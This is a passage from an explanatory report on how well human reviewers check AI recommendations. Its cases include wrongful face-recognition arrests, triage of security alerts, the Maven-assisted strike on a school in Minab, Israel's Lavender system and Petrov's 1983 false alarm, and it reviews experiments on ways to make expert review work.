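Other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. An employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told the police that he had never been to the city. A search of licence-plate cameras had not found his vehicles nearby in the days around the incident. His lawsuit, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (ACLU of Florida, 2026), alleges that the application left all this out, along with the poor quality of the image and physical differences between him and the suspect. If so, the judge reviewed the case without the evidence that cast doubt on the match.

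In June 2026, the ACLU counted 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false face recognition match. The count doesn't show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many searches end in an arrest. It is also a minimum, because people may never learn that a face search led the police to them. In a Cleveland murder case, the police did not tell the judge who approved a search warrant that they were relying on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge excluded the evidence found in the search, and prosecutors appealed.

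A mistaken face recognition match can lead to months in jail. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent about six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) blames another arrest, in Jacksonville, on both weak police work and the misuse of face recognition.

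Under many police rules, a match is only a lead. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers local forces a model policy stating that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of evidence that an arrest requires. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. He alleges in a lawsuit that the force had a similar rule but that the detective relied on the match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Vizcay Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

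On 6 November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's claim. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also denied the detective, at least at this stage, the qualified immunity that often protects American officials from being sued personally. He did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges, but the ruling gives officers a personal reason to look for other evidence, which a department's written policy may not.

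A match may also come from outside the police. A wrongful-arrest case in Reno, Nevada, involves one from a private security system. According to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the police department's liability depends largely on how it trained its officers. Detroit's two examiners and supervisor would not help in such a case if the officer received the match directly from a business.

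### Sorting security alerts

In a security operations centre, analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Detection software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country. A junior analyst triages the alert, either closing it as harmless or passing it to a more senior colleague.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the number of alerts at tens of thousands a day, of which a negligible fraction are real break-ins. Reviewing 20,000 alerts at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 125 analysts. Wei, Tay and colleagues say in *CORTEX* (2025) that this overload leads to burnout and missed threats.

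AI can reduce analysts' workload at several stages of alert screening. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 87 core studies and divides the work into four stages. Software filters out alerts that are probably harmless, ranks the rest, groups those that seem to belong to the same attack, and uses a language model to add context. Analysts may therefore see only the alerts that the AI has selected. If it wrongly filters out a real attack, they can't correct the mistake because they never see the alert.

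Newer systems also investigate alerts. In the benchmark built for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an AI agent starts from one alert, searches the network's records for evidence and reaches a decision. Wei and colleagues split the job between several agents, which study the sequence of activity, gather evidence from other systems and combine the findings into a decision that a person can audit. This should make an alert quicker to review because the evidence is already in one place, but the analyst still has to notice if the agent failed to look somewhere.

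More human review does not always mean more attacks caught. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects 98.4% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts in the model correctly recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. The published results fit a simple rule in which the system acts on any alert that the analysts have no time to review:

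$$D = 0.984\,(1 - 0.10\,r), \qquad F = 0.143\,(1 - 0.95\,r)$$

When analysts review 12% of alerts, about 97% of attacks and about 13% of harmless events lead to action. When they review every alert, those shares fall to 88.5% and 0.7%, respectively.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 events are attacks. If analysts review every alert instead of 12% of them, they prevent nearly 12,000 more needless responses but let almost nine more attacks through. Full review is the better choice only if missing an attack is less than about 1,400 times as bad as a needless response. These results are based on assumed accuracies, not measurements of real analysts. The model also holds analysts' accuracy constant however many alerts they review, so it probably makes full review look better than it would be.

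*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that an assistant called CyberAlly cut false positives from 70% to 35% in a simulated security centre. If those are shares of all alerts and CyberAlly kept every real one, a queue of 100 alerts would shrink to 46. But the lower false-positive rate doesn't show whether CyberAlly also discarded real attacks. The exercise was also much easier than work in a real centre, because 30% of the alerts were real before CyberAlly sorted them, and in a working centre almost none are.

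The evidence on written summaries is better. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or added mistakes. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were clearer and more consistent. An analyst who reads only the finished summary may not notice a missing detail, just as a lawyer can't find a missing argument by checking citations.

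Less is documented about how often analysts agree with AI triage, perhaps because many don't use AI to make triage decisions. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that analysts mainly used language models to understand alerts and seldom to decide how to triage them. The analysts were mostly making their own judgments with AI help rather than validating decisions made by the AI.

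An agreement rate would also be hard to interpret. If an analyst and an AI each closed 99% of alerts at random, they would agree on 98% of them. To learn anything, a centre would have to look at the few alerts that either of them marked for escalation. Even then, there may be no settled right answer. *REFINE* notes that triage standards change over time and that managers and analysts disagree about them.

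Some attacks leave no time for review. If an intruder can copy or encrypt files within minutes, an alert that waits an hour in a queue may be useless even if the analyst then judges it correctly. CyberAlly's users dealt with this by moving from human in the loop to human on the loop. At first, analysts verified its decisions, for example when it classified emails as malicious. Once they trusted it, they let it act alone on more matters while they supervised and reversed blocks it had imposed by mistake.

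Reviewing an action afterwards works if the action is easy to undo. An analyst can unblock an internet address in seconds, and the only harm is the interruption. The simulation included the machinery that loads ships, and shutting that down could stop a port for hours before anyone finds out that the alarm was false. A security team therefore has to decide in advance which actions the system may take without approval, because there may be no chance to ask for it once an alert arrives.

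## Analysts and commanders approving AI-assisted military action

Unlike a security team's mistaken block, a missile strike cannot be undone, so every check on a military target has to happen before the strike. Analysts, lawyers and commanders make these checks one after another. Software now helps them propose and process targets much faster, but several of the checks still depend on the same information.

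### How a building becomes a target

US doctrine divides targeting into six phases, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. A commander sets objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, and specialists work out which weapons suit each one. The commander then decides what to strike and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Staff can prepare a strike on a fixed site, such as a naval base, years ahead, but may have only minutes to prepare one on a moving vehicle.

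Most of the checking happens before the commander decides. A file may still list a building as a rocket store, which it was in 2016, even though a dairy has since moved in.

| Check | Question | Likely answer with the old file |
|---|---|---|
| Target development (analysts) | What is this building, and who uses it? | A rocket store |
| Vetting (intelligence staff) | Is the intelligence accurate? | Yes, unless someone looks at newer photographs |
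| Legal review (military lawyer) | Would a strike be lawful? | Yes, because a rocket store is a lawful target |
| Harm estimate (targeting staff) | How many civilians might die? | Few or none |
| Approval (commander) | Is the strike worth it? | Yes |

The lawyer and the commander both apply the right test to a false description. Only someone who compares the file with a newer source can find the dairy, and that comparison is mainly part of vetting. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

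Military staff can use Palantir's Maven Smart System at nearly every step of targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google left the programme in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The system now combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and match them with munitions, and it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. A person still approves each strike, so the system has a human in the loop.

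Reports differ on how much the language model Claude did in the US war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article carried in the Oman Observer, states that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be roughly right if Claude helped staff choose from lists that analysts had compiled earlier. Even a model that only summarises can affect an approval, for example by leaving out the date of the photograph a file relies on.

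### What the law requires before a strike

The main duty to check comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians. Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether a school or other normally civilian building has a military use must presume that it does not.

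The United States has not joined the protocol, but the duty to verify binds it as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) applied the duty to the war in Iran on that basis.

What counts as feasible depends on the time, information and resources available. Staff tracking a vehicle can do less than staff with years to study a fixed building. AI can make the duty more demanding, because a check that was too slow when it took a day may be feasible when it takes seconds. Even in a campaign with hundreds of strikes a day, commanders can often make time for the check, because the attacker often chooses the number and date of strikes, and a strike on a building can wait.

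Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that speed and scale together make it harder for people to intervene and to reach legal judgements, and that answers in ordinary language hide the complexity of the calculations behind them. Approving more targets leads to more wrongful strikes even if the target files are as accurate as before. Suppose reviewers receive one list a day, 1% of the files are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. A list of 100 targets then leads to one wrongful strike every two days, and a list of 1,000 leads to five every day. If the faster pace means that reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, the longer list leads to eight every day.

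US policy on autonomy in weapons doesn't deal with this problem. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, before development and again before use. The directive applies to weapon systems, which don't include programs that only propose targets to people. The review requirement also doesn't cover a cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer, because the missile doesn't select its own target. The military can therefore comply with the directive while an officer approves a long list of software recommendations after a glance at each.

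Britain's equivalent rules, set out in the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, are broader and cover AI throughout the ministry's work, including decision support. The directive focuses more on assigning responsibility and managing risk than on how long a reviewer must spend on a target.

In the United States, the main changes of 2026 have favoured speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy in January, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding and spread its use, as Hudson writes in a Foreign Policy in Focus commentary.

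### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school's walls were blue and pink, and it had had an online presence for years.

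The American target database, MIDB, still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to MIDB, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

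Intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries against recent images or data from another agency. The entry may have been so old because Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the target data. The school was put on what a letter to Hegseth calls "lists of verified targets" (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). If reviewers saw the same label, they would have had little reason to check the target again.

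A team of civilian-harm specialists might have looked anyway. By September, Bloomberg had interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what they said. On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. According to the officials, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline overstates the findings, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also reports the missing review and connects it with staff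 cuts.

The order for an extensive assault came in late February. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff completed work on target lists in minutes that had taken hours in earlier wars. Maven's recommended targets included the Minab site. According to Bloomberg's sources, some CENTCOM personnel expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

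If that is right, they made an omission error, because they took the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that nothing was wrong. A missing warning leaves a reviewer with nothing to evaluate, unlike the recommendation that the cadets judged in the West Point experiment.

CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

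In one account, staff waited for a warning that never came, and in the other, commanders ignored warnings they received. Both could be true if the alerts gave only the age of an entry and staff expected one that would report, for example, a playground in the latest photograph. Alerts about age also become less useful as they become more common, since an alert on 600 of 1,000 entries wouldn't single out the school.

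The missiles struck during the school morning. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Before the fuller investigations, Just Security counted three missiles and asked whether anyone had reassessed the target between strikes, but later findings point to two. If Zakeri's timing is right, there was no realistic chance to do so, and the last useful check had to come before the first launch.

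Airwars (2026), a nonprofit that records civilian casualties, identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered an earlier figure of 168 to 156, counting a six-month-old fetus among the dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Cohen, while Iranian authorities told the New York Times soon after the strike that the toll was at least 175. The early figures came before DNA testing had identified many of the victims.

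### Human error or too much trust in Maven

In March, Albergotti reported for Semafor that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. According to these sources, analysts missed changes in satellite images and either missed or failed to enter public information about the school. The site was a fixed target on a list the United States had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. By this account, AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it.

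Albergotti also reports that human reviewers normally check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer analysis by software that compares old and new images. This process should have worked, but it was unclear whether anyone had requested the analysis. A reviewer who saw only the current photograph and the old description would have had little reason to request it.

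In September, Bloomberg described excessive reliance on AI as one of several failures, along with old intelligence and too few staff. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts agree on where the error began. The database was wrong years before Maven recommended anything, so Palantir and Semafor's sources are right that the software did not invent the target. Bloomberg's sources described why nobody caught the error. Removing a check can make an accident more likely even when the original error came from somewhere else.

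It is harder to tell whether a slower process without Maven would have saved the school. Staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the database, so more time on the same file might not have helped. Armed forces also made such mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike on misidentified people that killed 10 civilians. Still, a larger civilian-harm team would at least have had a reason to ask who used the buildings around the base, and a commander who acted on the warnings about old data could have left the site off the first day's target list.

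Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If so, a command could not have gone back to experienced reviewers in place of Maven, because there were too few of them.

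CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more public information and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A second check by software may well catch the next site with a playground that is wrongly listed as a military target. It also gives staff more reason to trust a target listing when Maven flags nothing. The system still can't correct the official database, so an error that an analyst finds in Maven could return in the next war unless someone also changes the original entry.

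### Who answers for the strike

Just Security separates two possible breaches of the law. One is hitting a civilian building, although the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith mistake about the target does not break the rule. The other is failing to verify the target, which is a breach in itself. The article doubts that relying on entries years out of date could satisfy the duty to do everything feasible to verify it, since the building was fixed and visible in public satellite images.

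The Just Security analysis considers a war crime less likely, because the international offence requires someone to attack a civilian building intentionally, and nobody in the chain seemed to have known that it was a school. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian site, according to EconoTimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. CNN's report about bypassed warnings came after the Just Security analysis, and it could matter to a court whether a commander knew that a file might be wrong or trusted it. But a commander could know that a list contained old entries without knowing that one of them was a school.

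For an American service member, dereliction of duty under military law is a more realistic charge, because negligence is enough. But a prosecutor would have to tie the failure to a particular person, and choosing the last person to click may be the easiest option but not the fairest. The candidates include the DIA staff who did not update the entry, those who built databases that don't share information, whoever vetted the target, and the commander who approved it.

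The Pentagon has not published its findings. It opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The investigating officer submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. On 19 May the head of CENTCOM said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had still not ordered a standard review in which DIA analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation had replaced that review, and attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years.

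In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. AP (2026) reported that President Donald Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in the summer that he had not read the report. The delay affects more than accountability, because CENTCOM restricted access to the interviews with those involved, and officers who were still approving strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

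### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command produced an intelligence report stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

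Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the material on board. They called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN did not report what the ship was carrying, and CENTCOM did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

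Human review narrowly succeeded. It succeeded because someone asked where the claim about the cargo came from, not because the commander weighed the boarding more carefully. If the claim had been true, boarding might have been a reasonable decision.

The error was hard to see because of how the report was passed on. The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the material, but people further along received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report and may have trusted it as they would an analyst's own work. They also couldn't check a ship's cargo as easily as a judge can look up a case to see whether it exists. If a note beside the claim had stated that a chatbot had identified the material and that nobody had confirmed it, they would have known what to check first.

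### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Unlike the software at Minab, which recommended a place, an Israeli system called Lavender reportedly recommended people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender rated residents by how much they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

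According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's choices and found about 90% of them correct. It then approved the lists for wide use. One officer said that, for junior militants, he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The army often bombed the men in their homes at night, when their families were there.

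If the 10% error rate had held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked. Checking that each target was a man could remove only the women among them. The officers described other errors, such as marking police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. A reviewer who listens to a male voice for 20 seconds would approve nearly all of these people. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

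The error rate also includes only mistakes about who the target was. A correct identification doesn't show whether the man was at home when the bomb fell or how many other people were there. These are separate questions under the rules on precautions, and a reviewer would need different information to answer them.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

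Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that combines intelligence about a person could also help to rank people. The disagreement about review is factual, over whether analysts examined each target independently or spent 20 seconds confirming the sex of many of them. Both accounts could be accurate if the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing their shifts, because tired officers in the first weeks of a war may not follow official procedure. Records of how long each reviewer spent and what they opened could settle much of the disagreement, but the military has not released them.

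### What the Somalia figures show

Defenders of AI targeting argue that it can spare civilians by making strikes more precise. Shabibi tested this claim for Airwars using records from Somalia, where the United States introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures.

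| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Strikes increased by a factor of 2.4 and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3. The share of strikes with reported casualties rose from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

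Maven may have had little to do with either increase. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That change alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths in each. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. The title of the version in The Intercept, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events but could lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is better supported. Still, the figures don't rule out a benefit, because the looser rules could have hidden one.

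During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was trained on his compound. The Maven software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. The software seems to have been right that a vehicle was there, but the commander had to judge whether the people in it were a threat in the middle of a raid, with almost no time to find out.

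### Nuclear warning

In a nuclear crisis, a false warning could do far more harm, and officers may have only minutes to check it. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

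Petrov had little direct evidence, but he had reasons beyond the satellite data to doubt the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack. To illustrate how much the first reason can matter, suppose the odds of an attack on a given night are 1 to 100,000, and the system always detects a real attack but also raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then raises the odds of an attack to about 1 to 100. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, the odds fall to about 1 to 10,000.

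An AI system that merged the satellite and radar data into one confidence score could be more accurate on an ordinary night, but it could also hide the disagreement that made Petrov suspicious. An officer who sees only "97% likely" cannot tell whether the radar agreed, had not yet reported, or had been discounted by the software. There is also little past data for testing such a score, since no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack.

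In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first joint US-Chinese statement of this kind, though it is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It rules out what would be the most dangerous arrangement, a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself.

But the statement covers the decision, which Petrov did not make. His job was to judge the information Soviet leaders would have used to make it. The people preparing to board the Chinese ship had full control over whether to go ahead, and they nearly did so because of a chatbot's mistake. The United States and China could keep their promise while software determines which warnings reach their leaders and how certain those warnings appear.

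## Ways to make expert review work

Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he already had an idea of what a real attack would look like. Several remedies for weak review are meant to give other reviewers the same advantage, by having them form a view before they see the AI's advice or making them stop and think about the advice. Other remedies change which cases reach the reviewer, or add a second reviewer. All of them require time or money, and most of the evidence comes from doctors, students and online volunteers, not from judges, police officers or intelligence analysts.

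### Judging before seeing the advice

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, studies the issues in a case and forms a preliminary view before she reads her law clerk's memo, which she then uses to test that view. Dominguez Braswell (2026) explains in *Judges On AI* that AI often has the same place in her work, "the middle, not at either end". Her chambers don't let AI evaluate evidence, draft opinions or recommend outcomes, so she has less to guard against than a judge who receives a risk score. But a bail judge could work in the same order if the software hid the score until the judge had recorded a provisional decision.

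Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in an experiment on predicting rearrest. One group saw the algorithm's prediction along with the question, while the other made its own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. The two groups performed about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the order made little difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the results by comparing each group with a perfectly rational person who had the same information. This benchmark was slightly lower for the group that judged first, so its members had made better use of the advice to perform equally well. This favours judging first, although doing so did not make the predictions noticeably more accurate.

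A 2026 trial with 70 doctors, however, gave some support for showing the AI's analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had some doctors see an AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own, and others give their own first. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, then compared the two analyses and criticised both. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, a statistically significant difference.

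This doesn't mean that seeing the advice first is safer. The AI averaged 87% by itself, so doctors who followed it more closely would usually score higher. To compare the two orders as safeguards, a trial would need plenty of cases in which the AI was badly wrong.

The trial also found signs that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's analysis. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answer. A reviewer may take such agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects the reviewer's own view. Software that hides the AI's advice from the reviewer should therefore also hide the reviewer's first view from the AI until the AI has answered.

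Judging first takes longer. In Everett and colleagues' study, cases took 92 seconds longer on average when the doctor went first, or about an hour more over 40 cases, after excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions. People also tend to stick to an answer once they have given it, as they did in Berger and colleagues' data. Judging first therefore makes most sense when the expert is about as good as the AI, or knows things that the AI doesn't.

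### Prompts that force thought

Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes a person reason. Long before AI, medicine and aviation used such steps, including checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to the summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people over-relied on the AI less when they were forced to think about a suggestion than when they were only shown an explanation. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

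A prompt to look for faults can reduce over-reliance and still make decisions worse, because it can also lead people to reject good advice. Suppose a prompt raises the share of errors a reviewer catches from 50% to 65%, and the share of right advice they override from 10% to 15%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the reviewer corrects 45 more errors per 1,000 cases and wrongly overrides 35 more right answers. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer corrects only 15 more errors and wrongly overrides 45 more right answers. The mixed later results on judging first fit this arithmetic, since the doctors were working with an AI that was better than they were.

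The wording and position of a prompt also matter. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures when only a rejection required typing, so an organisation that wants reasons should ask for them whether the reviewer accepts or rejects. However, an official who must write a reason 80 times a day may soon start pasting the same sentence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features the AI had highlighted before giving a final answer. This can show that someone read the explanation, but not that they considered whether it was right.

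### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes an error easier to find. If a legal research tool links each claim to a page of a judgment, the lawyer can check the claim against that page. A note that two faces match "around the eyes" gives an examiner little to check, but may still sound convincing.

Experiments have found both effects. In a 2021 study described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. Since simple explanations had opposite effects in the two studies, their effect may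 depend on whether they let people verify the answer or only give them a plausible reason to accept it.

Explanations may change little for experienced reviewers. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, dermatologists who received advice on skin cancer with an explanation were no more accurate than those who received the advice alone. The charts of AI bias in the parole experiment were also a kind of explanation, and their apparent benefit may have come from uneven numbers of cases.

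A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that advice marked "90%" is right nine times out of ten. Suppose a face search marks 100 leads "90%" but only 60 are right. An examiner who believes the score will accept too many, especially from blurred images, where they have little else to go on. Even a calibrated score doesn't show which leads are wrong, since the ten wrong leads in 100 would also be marked "90%". The EDPS suggests displaying confidence levels after describing a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. That experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads experts, but it doesn't show that displaying confidence levels prevents this.

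### Withholding advice on some cases

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) trained a rule to decide when to show people an algorithm's risk prediction, and tested it on participants who each assessed 50 defendants. Among participants who always received the prediction, it was more accurate than their own first estimate in only 42% of cases, so in the rest it could at best confirm what they already thought.

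Withholding AI advice on some decisions may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. The AI withheld its advice from about half of them on two of the first six decisions, then advised everyone on the last two. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had sometimes gone without advice switched to the AI's choice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received it. Among everyone else, the rate was lower for those who had sometimes gone without advice (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

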